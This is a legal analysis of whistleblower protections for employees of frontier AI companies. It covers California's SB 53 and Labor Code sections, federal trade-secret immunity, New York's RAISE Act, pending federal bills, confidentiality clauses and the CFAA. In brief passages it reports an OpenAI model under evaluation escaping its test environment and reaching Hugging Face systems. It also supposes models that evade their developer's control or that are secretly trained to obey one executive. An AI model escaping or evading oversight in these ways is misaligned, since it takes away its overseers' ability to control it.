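Suppose an executive has someone copy model weights to a server that the company's access rules don't cover. If the executive plans to take the weights to a competitor, the copying is probably criminal theft of trade secrets. If the executive intends them for a foreign government, it may be economic espionage. If nobody knows the purpose, counsel can turn to the framework, which must describe how a large developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties". A breach is easy to identify if the framework requires two people to approve every transfer, but hard to identify if it only promises "appropriate controls". The company may also argue that the executive's order was sufficient authorization. At a smaller company with no binding framework, an executive who copies the weights with the board's approval and keeps them in the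 country may not have broken any law.

A hidden training run is harder to match to a law, because no general federal statute makes companies announce their training runs. SB 53 requires a public transparency report when a company deploys a new frontier model, but "deploy" means making the model available to third parties, so a model that only a few executives use doesn't require a report. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a company that never assessed the hidden model has nothing to summarize. The better argument again relies on the company's framework, which has to cover internal use. If the company promised to assess every model above a certain size and skipped this one, it has probably violated SB 53. The employee therefore needs both a log of the run and the promise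 or statement that it contradicts.

False safety statements to a regulator are the clearest case. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it, and forbids large developers to mislead anyone about their compliance with their framework. The act excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, so the date of an internal test result can matter as much as the result. A company that knowingly and willfully lies to a federal agency about something material probably also commits a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, even if it volunteered the information.

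A frontier developer can also break the law by failing to report a "critical safety incident." It has 15 days to report one to the state, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. At a publicly traded company, a false safety statement may also deceive investors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, may then protect the employee who reports it.

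The fourth example, a model used against political opponents, could involve many acts. If the model breaks into an opponent's email, the people who ordered it have probably violated the CFAA. Intercepting private messages may violate wiretap law, and giving a federal candidate free use of the model may be an illegal corporate contribution. But a private company can generally compile files on its critics from public posts, or have a model write persuasive messages for one side, without breaking the law. SB 53's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claims its model is politically neutral doesn't violate that ban, though it may violate consumer protection law. If the user is a government agency, it is subject to constitutional limits that don't bind a private company, and counsel should review its conduct separately.

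### Who may report in California, and to whom

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees in every industry. An employer may not stop an employee from disclosing information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The section also forbids retaliation, and it applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job.

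The section requires a somewhat stronger belief than the federal immunity, which requires only a suspicion, but an employee who turns out to be wrong can still meet the standard. It generally doesn't cover contractors, although LawAI thinks some who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue that they are really employees. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice from a California state university, also lists unsafe working conditions among the things employees may report, but this only helps employees whose own workplace is dangerous, not those worried about danger to the public.

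SB 53 added section 1107.1 to the California Labor Code to protect "covered employees" of frontier developers, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee with reasonable cause may report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

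The Office of Emergency Services is missing from this list, even though companies send it their incident reports. A covered employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law should therefore go to the Attorney General, and the section allows them to use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This probably makes little difference, since the U.S. Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. Luskin also doubts whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, which is a better reason for caution.

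It is also unclear whom the law covers. The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized access to model weights that results in loss of property. LawAI observes that a broad reading could cover anyone responsible for information security. A narrow reading would cover only the team that handles catastrophic risk. An engineer who controls access to weights has a good argument for being covered, but a product engineer who happens to notice something has a weaker one.

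Employees who are not covered can still report violations of SB 53, because section 1107.1 expressly preserves their rights under section 1102.5. However, they lose protection for reporting a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken.

Large developers must also run an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously, and must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Employees can use the channel if they report in good faith, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI warns that an employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause could lose their anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1.

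If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI considers far too small to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

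### The threshold for a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
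- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and a fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage.

A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anything happens, and any employee can report a violation of law that has hurt nobody. The San Francisco Public Press confused two definitions when it reported that, apart from predicted catastrophes, employees get protection only after someone has been hurt. Most types of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that term determines which employees are covered and what the company must report. The statute requires reasonable cause, not proof, although Tracy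 Rosenberg of the group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" and demonstrable proof.

Still, the threshold is very high. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would seem not to qualify, and hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not either. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a recent case in which an OpenAI model under evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They doubt that current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. In California, a covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to foresee mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and few people would predict either from a break-in at one company.

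### When a human gives the orders

LawAI argues that the definition leaves out any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs a model to commit, no matter how large. If so, section 1107.1 does little about executives who misuse their own models. The argument is based on the words "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An executive who picks the targets and approves each step is clearly supervising. The bill's history supports LawAI's reading. An early draft that LawAI analyzed referred to conduct with "limited human intervention", and the final wording is narrower.

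But LawAI's wording is too broad for some cases, because a person can direct a model without supervising it. Suppose an executive tells a thousand AI agents to shut down a political movement's networks and lets them choose the targets and methods. A human started the attack, but an employee could argue that nobody meaningfully supervised it. The Legislature's findings mention risks from "malicious uses" as well as malfunctions, with AI-enabled hacking as an example, and the act requires courts to interpret it liberally.

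The human's role also makes no difference if the model helps to make one of the listed weapons, because that part of the definition doesn't mention supervision. A model secretly trained to obey one executive against the company's wishes might count as evading its developer's control. The company would argue that the executive was acting for the developer, and I don't think either side would win easily.

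LawAI is right about the ordinary case, in which a leader closely directs an attack. Surveillance, blackmail or election meddling would also rarely cause enough casualties or damage to meet the threshold, whoever ordered them.

The narrow definition hurts employees mainly when a leader's misuse is legal, or when it is too early to identify a crime. Directing a cyberattack or a murder is a crime, so any California employee may report it under section 1102.5, and the federal immunity covers the trade secrets in a confidential report to officials.

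### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

The state and federal protections do not match:

| | Federal immunity | § 1102.5 | § 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Any individual | Any employee | Covered employees of frontier developers |
| Subject | Suspected violation of law | Violation of a statute, rule or regulation | Violation of SB 53, or danger from a catastrophic risk |
| Belief | Suspicion | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
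| Protects against | Trade secret liability | Retaliation | Retaliation |

Suppose a safety tester at a large developer finds that a new model gives expert help with making a pathogen. The company reports the result honestly, follows its framework and decides to release the model anyway. The tester sends the Attorney General a warning with the test transcripts attached. Section 1107.1 bars the company from firing the tester for this. But the tester does not suspect a violation of law, so the federal immunity does not apply, and the company could sue over any trade secrets in the transcripts.

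No provision of SB 53 expressly closes this gap. The Legislature evidently expected reports to contain secrets, because it exempted covered employees' reports from the state's public records law and told officials to "strongly consider" trade secret risks before passing reports on. But neither rule frees the employee from liability. Section 5 supports the company, since it provides that the act does not relieve anyone of duties under other law or limit existing rights and remedies.

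The tester would still have two reasonable arguments. First, SB 53 does not define retaliation, so a lawsuit meant to punish a report may count. Second, the act bars a company from enforcing a contract or policy that prevents a protected report. The tester could argue that they therefore had no duty to keep the information from the Attorney General, and so did not misappropriate it. But a state law cannot add an exception to the DTSA, and an employee would be unwise to depend on these arguments.

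Describing the danger without handing over the technical material is safer, and the Attorney General can request that material from the company. An employee who suspects that the company has also misled the public or failed to follow its framework can show the evidence to a lawyer under the immunity.

### The argument over narrow coverage

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees, but amendments in early September 2025 limited protection to staff in safety roles, according to the Public Press. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The Signals Network, a group that supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft and called the change concerning. The Public Press also found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads protect more workers and more kinds of safety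 report than SB 53 does.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise by arguing that more people would use the protections unfairly if too many qualified, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. LawAI mostly criticizes the limits but sees one advantage in them, which is that the employees closest to the risk are likely to make better-informed reports. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it a "very bold new step" to protect reports about practices that may be legal.

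The critics are right that contractors should qualify, particularly because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities. The trade secret argument against including them is weak. It is a good reason to limit who may receive a report, but SB 53 already does that, and a rival learns nothing when a contractor writes to the Attorney General. The concern about poorly informed reports is more serious, but the requirement of reasonable cause already deals with much of it.

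### New York

New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, already protects reports of dangers that break no law. The employee must reasonably believe that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. The statute also covers many independent contractors. An employee must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegality and describe New York as the exception, though Illinois has a similar rule on danger.

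Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's new AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 and signed amendments to it in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, and it gives the state's Department of Financial Services power to write and enforce rules. The act has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so employees will rely on section 740.

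The RAISE Act will still help employees, because it creates new duties that a company can violate. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. From January, an employee who suspects that a company has concealed an incident from New York can point to a violation of law, so the federal immunity will cover a confidential report. For a danger that breaks no law, New York has the same gap as California, because section 740 protects employees from retaliation but not from a federal trade secret claim.

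### The proposals in Congress

None of the main federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (*S. 1792*) in May 2025, and BillTrack50 lists no action after its referral to committee the same day. The bill would protect employees who report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. It has no casualty threshold. LawAI notes that it would also protect reports about security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal model weights. This might help an employee who sees an executive copy weights to an unsafe server.

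AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), a joint paper by two groups that study whistleblowing and AI risk, recommends deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill's wording on danger. Those words might require an employee to show both that a danger exists and that the company handled it badly. An employee who has just discovered a danger may not know how management will respond.

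In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They describe the amendment's coverage of contractors as an improvement, but according to AIWI the original bill also covers independent contractors. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December.

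The Great American AI Act, a broader draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has its own whistleblower protections. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the draft. The bill would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reporting and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that Congress does not pass before its term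 ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

These proposals have no effect on state law unless Congress enacts them. If Congress overrode SB 53's transparency rules, a company that ignored its own framework would no longer be violating California law, and an employee who reported it could lose both the protection of section 1102.5 and the federal immunity. Section 1102.5 itself would probably survive, because it is a general employment law. Whether section 1107.1 survived would depend on how Congress worded the override.

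The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also not fully protect employees who report dangers that break no law. Its stated purpose is to prohibit employment discrimination against whistleblowers, so it would protect the pathogen tester's job without granting immunity from a trade secret suit. A court might be more willing to read a federal right to report into the DTSA than a state one. Congress could settle the matter more simply by adding a few words to § 1833(b), extending its immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public.

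## What confidentiality clauses can and cannot forbid

The federal immunity does not cover breach of contract, so an AI employee who makes a lawful report may still face a claim under the agreements they signed. The relevant promises are usually spread across several documents: an offer letter, a confidentiality agreement, a handbook, equity grant documents and any separation agreement. Federal and state law stop companies from using these promises to block many reports to the government, but give employees much less protection against a clause that requires them to return every copy of company material.

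### Reading the contract clause by clause

The definition of confidential information determines what the other clauses cover. A typical definition includes anything non-public that an employee learns on the job, whether or not it would help a competitor. In a statement about its whistleblowing rules, OpenAI (2026) distinguished "between raising concerns and revealing company trade secrets" and said its agreements still prohibit revealing them, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures". But in the Raising Concerns Policy that came with the statement, OpenAI (2026) lists "exfiltration of internal information" as misconduct, and internal information need not be a trade secret.

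A broad definition of confidential information can keep people quiet even where it has no legal force. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025) quotes an AI employee who believed that going to the government "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed with the company". That belief was probably wrong if the employee would have been reporting a crime.

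A return-of-property clause requires employees to give back all company material when they leave, including copies, and often to certify in writing that they kept nothing. It usually covers every document, confidential or not, so a forgotten folder at home can be a breach. OpenAI's policy also restricts current employees. Its examples of theft include "taking OpenAI's documents outside of our IT system, unless protected by law". The exception matters to whistleblowers, but the policy doesn't explain what the law protects.

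A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. It can cover true statements about public facts, so it has little to do with secrecy. Companies usually ask for it in a separation agreement, in exchange for severance pay.

Under most company handbooks, employees agree that the company may inspect its accounts and devices, so a later complaint about invasion of privacy will probably fail. The clause can also expose conversations with a lawyer. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her attorney were not privileged, because she had sent them from a company computer after the company warned staff that it might read their messages. An employee who wants legal advice should ask for it from a personal phone and account, without forwarding any company files.

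An arbitration clause sends disputes between the employee and the company to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It doesn't bind the government, so it can't stop a report or an investigation, but a later retaliation claim may end up in a closed hearing. The company can also use the clause against the employee. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, published a critical book, Meta used an arbitration clause to bar her from promoting it, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The bar was still in force in late 2025. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act voids arbitration clauses for retaliation claims brought under it, if the employee signed the clause before the dispute arose. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal AI whistleblower proposals would do the same.

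A forfeiture clause lets the company cancel or buy back equity if the employee breaks a promise or refuses to make one. Business Insider points out that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay. The company can cancel the shares without first winning a lawsuit, which leaves the employee to sue.

The most helpful clause for a whistleblower is often near the end of the agreement and begins with words such as "nothing in this agreement prohibits". This carve-out exempts reports to the government from the contract's other restrictions. Some carve-outs name only the SEC, while others cover any agency. A requirement to notify the company or get its consent before reporting is a warning sign and may be illegal. Many carve-outs written with the SEC in mind also let the employee provide "documents or other information". That wording gives the employee a strong argument for handing over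 files, which a carve-out that mentions only "reporting" or "communicating" does not.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-known dispute over these clauses began in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo resigned as a researcher at OpenAI and the company asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity that had already vested.

The terms became public that May, when the news site Vox reported them. According to the report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. To keep their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity, departing staff were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days," according to a separation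 letter.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and that it should never have been in any document. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that it had been there since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. According to a Vox passage that the blogger Hasnain quotes, Kwon had signed the separation letter himself and Altman's signature was on related company documents, which makes these accounts harder to accept.

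OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and said it would release people who had already agreed to it.

No court ruled on the agreements. A former employee could have argued that OpenAI gave nothing in return for the promise, since the employee already owned the units. OpenAI could have answered that its equity documents made ownership conditional from the start. Few people would risk $2 million to find out which side was right, so the clause could work without being enforced.

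In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. Dropping the exit terms did not solve this problem, because the ordinary confidentiality agreements remained.

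### The complaint to the SEC

On July 1, 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, about a formal complaint they had recently filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The lawyer asked the agency to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements. The lawyer also asked it to review the company's efforts to comply with SEC rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024).

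According to Wilson and colleagues, the complaint's main allegations were that OpenAI had imposed harsh non-disparagement terms, made employees waive the financial rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers, and required them to get consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids impeding anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. It also cited a criminal statute against retaliating for truthful reports of federal offences.

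The alleged consent requirement is the most serious of these because it would let the company learn about a report before the regulator does. OpenAI denied that it ever tried to bar disclosures to regulators. In a letter to Altman on August 1, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had allowed each disclosure. He also asked for the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations, all by August 15.

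The SEC has not announced a penalty or any other result, and Wilson and colleagues still described the matter as unresolved in June 2025. That doesn't show the complaint failed, because the SEC normally investigates in private and often closes cases without an announcement.

The rule applies to privately held companies, including OpenAI. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. An agreement can violate the rule even without proof that it silenced anyone.

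The complaint also had to present a safety problem as a securities problem, so it alleged that OpenAI misled investors when it failed to keep its public commitments on safety. Wilson and colleagues observe that under this theory, employees of a company that had made no commitments would have nothing to report. California's SB 53 has since reduced that difficulty by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework that investors can read.

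### The companies' whistleblowing policies

OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, the first from a frontier AI company, and replaced it with a much longer version in January 2026. Under the new policy, employees and contractors are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not notify OpenAI in advance. The authorities include Congress and any government body that may lawfully receive reports. The policy also mentions the California Attorney General's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues", whether or not they involve a violation of law.

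This permission may help employees who report dangers that involve no violation of law, which the federal immunity does not cover. An OpenAI employee who sends the Attorney General dangerous test results could argue that the company consented to the disclosure in its policy, so there was no misappropriation. OpenAI would reply that freedom to "report concerns" is not permission to hand over secrets, and the theft example supports that reply. The argument is worth making if the company sues, but an employee shouldn't rely on it when deciding whether to send technical files.

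In December 2025 Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous AI capabilities. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the whistleblowing policy doesn't cover every violation of law or other misconduct, for which Anthropic has separate, unpublished policies. Employees can report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if the report concerns that officer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic said in a survey response that its unpublished rules include protections for external reporting.

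Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind pointed to Google's general code of conduct when the institute surveyed it, and that xAI's policy was not public. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. Staff can still ask for the internal version. In California, SB 53 also requires frontier developers to give covered employees a clear notice of their rights, for example on a workplace poster or in a yearly written notice.

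| Company | Public policy | Reports it covers | Copying or keeping documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, January 2026 | Misconduct and AI safety concerns, inside the company or to authorities | No express permission; taking documents out of company systems is theft "unless protected by law" |
| Anthropic | Partial policy, December 2025 | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, inside the company | AIWI's summary mentions no permission |
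| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | None by January 2026 | Not public | Not public |

An employee who reports inside the company rarely needs to copy a file, because the investigator can open it on the company's systems. But AIWI points out that under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty*, the Dodd-Frank Act's protections against retaliation don't cover a person who reports only internally and never to the SEC. It also warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable, since American technology companies usually keep the right to dismiss staff at any time.

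In October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that all three believe the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, but OpenAI denies this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that another, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator. The researchers say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

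Whoever is right, the dispute shows why the recipient matters. A private evaluator may understand a run log better than any official, but it is not an "outside authority" under OpenAI's policy, nor is it a listed recipient under the federal immunity or section 1107.1. An employee who shares material with an evaluator therefore depends on the company's permission, and should have it in writing.

### Terms that the law overrides

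Rule 21F-17 is the strongest federal limit on a confidentiality clause. It forbids a company to enforce, or threaten to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to impede communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The rule has an exception for some information that lawyers hold about their clients. It doesn't cover a report to the FBI about stolen model weights or a conversation with a journalist, and it leaves the rest of the contract in force.

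California's general ban on silencing employees, section 1102.5(a) of the Labor Code, covers reports of any illegality. It forbids an employer to make or enforce a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents a protected report, but one weakness is that it does not mention contracts. An employee can reply that a standard agreement everyone must sign is in effect a policy.

The second and more serious weakness is subdivision (g), which exempts from section 1102.5 both rules that protect the confidentiality of trade secret information and an employer's action against an employee who violates that confidentiality. A company could rely on this exemption to fire an engineer who gave the Attorney General a secret run log, even if the log proved a crime. The engineer's best answer is that a disclosure the federal immunity allows doesn't violate trade secret confidentiality. That seems right, but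 it only works if the engineer has met every condition of the immunity. An employee in California therefore has reason to follow the federal conditions closely even when the main worry is losing the job.

SB 53 partly fixes this for covered employees. Section 1107.1(a), reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the listed recipients. The section has no exception for trade secrets. Because it bars enforcing such contracts as well as making them, it should also apply to agreements that predate the act.

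Section 1107.1(b) adds that a developer may not "enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected under section 1102.5. This doesn't clearly cover agreements signed before 2026. It also doesn't protect employees outside the safety roles, who have to rely on section 1102.5 and argue that a contract counts as a policy.

The immunity notice that the DTSA requires doesn't cancel any clause, but an employee whose agreement includes the notice may be able to use it as a contractual defence, as Michael Pircio did.

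Where no statute applies, an employee can ask a court not to enforce a contract that is contrary to public policy. Courts usually ask whether the public interest clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing the term. This test comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow. A promise to hide a crime from the police is easy to challenge on this ground, but a promise not to reveal a lawful but frightening test result is much harder to challenge, because the court has to find a policy against keeping it secret.

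Courts have good reason to protect reports of crimes to the authorities, whatever a nondisclosure agreement says. LawAI concludes that companies can by default prevent most kinds of whistleblowing in most places with a broad enough agreement, which is too pessimistic about reports of crimes but more accurate about reports of dangers that involve no lawbreaking, especially outside California. LawAI is right that an agreement can deter employees even when a court might refuse to enforce it, because they have to decide whether to report before any judge has ruled.

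| Law | Terms it overrides | What remains enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Terms or threats that impede contact with SEC staff about a possible securities violation | Secrecy toward everyone else |
| § 1102.5(a) | Rules and policies that block reports of illegality to government or within the company | Rules protecting trade secrets; possibly individual contracts |
| § 1107.1(a) and (b) | Rules, policies and contracts that block a covered employee's protected reports | Secrecy toward the press, evaluators and other outsiders |
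| DTSA notice | None | The whole agreement, minus extra damages and legal fees under the DTSA if the notice is missing |
| Public policy | Terms whose harm to the public clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing them | Whatever the judge considers reasonable |

### Whether a right to report includes a right to keep copies

None of these laws expressly gives an employee the right to copy a document or keep one. Rule 21F-17 protects "communicating", the two California sections protect "disclosing information", and the federal immunity protects "disclosure". A company can accept that an employee was free to talk to the Attorney General and still demand its files back.

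The employee has a good argument that the right to report must include some right to documents. One engineer's memory of an alarming log is unlikely to persuade an official to investigate a large company, and the people the log incriminates may be able to delete it. If a return clause made the employee give up all proof before reporting, the company could make the report ineffective without forbidding it.

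The company also has a good argument against employees taking copies. An engineer who describes the log precisely, including its date and where the company stores it, gives investigators enough to demand the original. The company's copy is usually better evidence, and nobody can accuse the employee of altering it. A private copy of model weights or customer data can also leak, even after the government has its own copy.

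Courts have so far taken a middle position. Orrick's *Whistleblower's Ability to Breach Confidentiality Agreement* (2017) explains that in *Erhart v. BofI*, a federal judge in California treated a bank auditor's reports to the government as protected despite his confidentiality agreement, but left him to prove that his copying was reasonable. The right to report may therefore excuse an employee for taking relevant documents, but a judge will decide that afterwards.

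An employee has a weaker case for keeping a personal copy of a document than for giving it to an official. Once an agency has the document, the employee can rarely claim to need another copy in order to report it. They may still want one to prove retaliation, but they can ask for it through discovery if they sue, and a lawyer can demand that the company preserve it. These routes are slower and depend on the company's honesty, but the employee doesn't have to break a clause that requires returning company documents.

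A separation agreement may include a statement that the employee has returned everything. If the employee has given copies to a lawyer who still has them, that statement would be false, and the company could use it to attack the employee's credibility even if the original disclosure was lawful. The lawyer should read the statement before the employee signs, and may be able to negotiate an exception for material given to counsel or the government. The company may violate Rule 21F-17 if it insists on knowing exactly what the SEC received.

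## Computer access, theft and other crimes

An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit, but some ways of gathering evidence can also lead to prison. Entering a closed computer system, secretly recording a private conversation in California and taking classified files home are crimes even when the employee is trying to expose more serious wrongdoing. Theft of trade secrets is different, because a federal prosecutor must prove that the employee intended someone other than the owner to profit from the secrets.

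The federal immunity helps with few of these offences, and § 1833(b)(5) expressly leaves liability for unlawful access in place.

### *Van Buren* and the closed gate

The CFAA punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. The basic offence carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for financial gain or to further another crime or tort, or if the information is worth more than $5,000, as many technical files at an AI company would be.

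The meaning of "authorization" decides most cases against employees. Federal appeals courts long disagreed about whether an employee who is allowed to open a file for work violates the act by opening it for another purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) names four circuits that were willing to treat this as a violation and three that read the act more narrowly. In June 2021 the Supreme Court adopted roughly the narrower view.

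Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a licence-plate database for money. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for law enforcement. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under the act, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" covered the circumstances of the search, which would mean that anyone who broke a rule about purpose exceeded authorized access. The majority read "so" as "by using that computer". A person allowed to open Folder Y therefore does not violate the act by opening it for a forbidden reason, but may violate it by taking a file from Folder X if that folder is off limits to them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion calls the question of whether a person may access a given part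 of a computer system a "gates-up-or-down inquiry".

In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas compared Van Buren to someone who has permission to enter land for one purpose and enters it for another. If his view had won, an engineer whose company limited its systems to business use could have committed a federal crime by opening an ordinary run log to look for evidence.

In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technology can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too. The Congressional Research Service imagines an employer that bans staff from opening the games folder but does not lock it. On one reading of the footnote, an employee who plays solitaire there might violate the act, though other passages in the opinion suggest that a violation requires some kind of hacking. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, favours a test based on authentication,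 meaning a check on who the user is, such as a password, and distinguishes real barriers from mere "speed bumps". An AI company may well have both, such as a locked directory for model weights and a wiki page that tells most staff to keep out of another directory their accounts can open.

The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, had reached a similar result nine years before the Supreme Court. In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), it held that the CFAA covers violations of restrictions on access to information but not of restrictions on its use. Its latest reading of the act is also narrow. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Smith wrote for the court that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers through Perplexity's AI shopping assistant, because the user accessed them, with the assistant as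 a tool. Judge Smith added that courts must resolve real ambiguity in the CFAA against liability, because it is mainly a criminal statute.

The ruling covers only the facts in that case, but it bears on engineers who do much of their work through AI agents. If the user is the one who enters, an engineer who tells an agent to search a restricted directory has probably entered it, even if the agent's own permissions allow the search.

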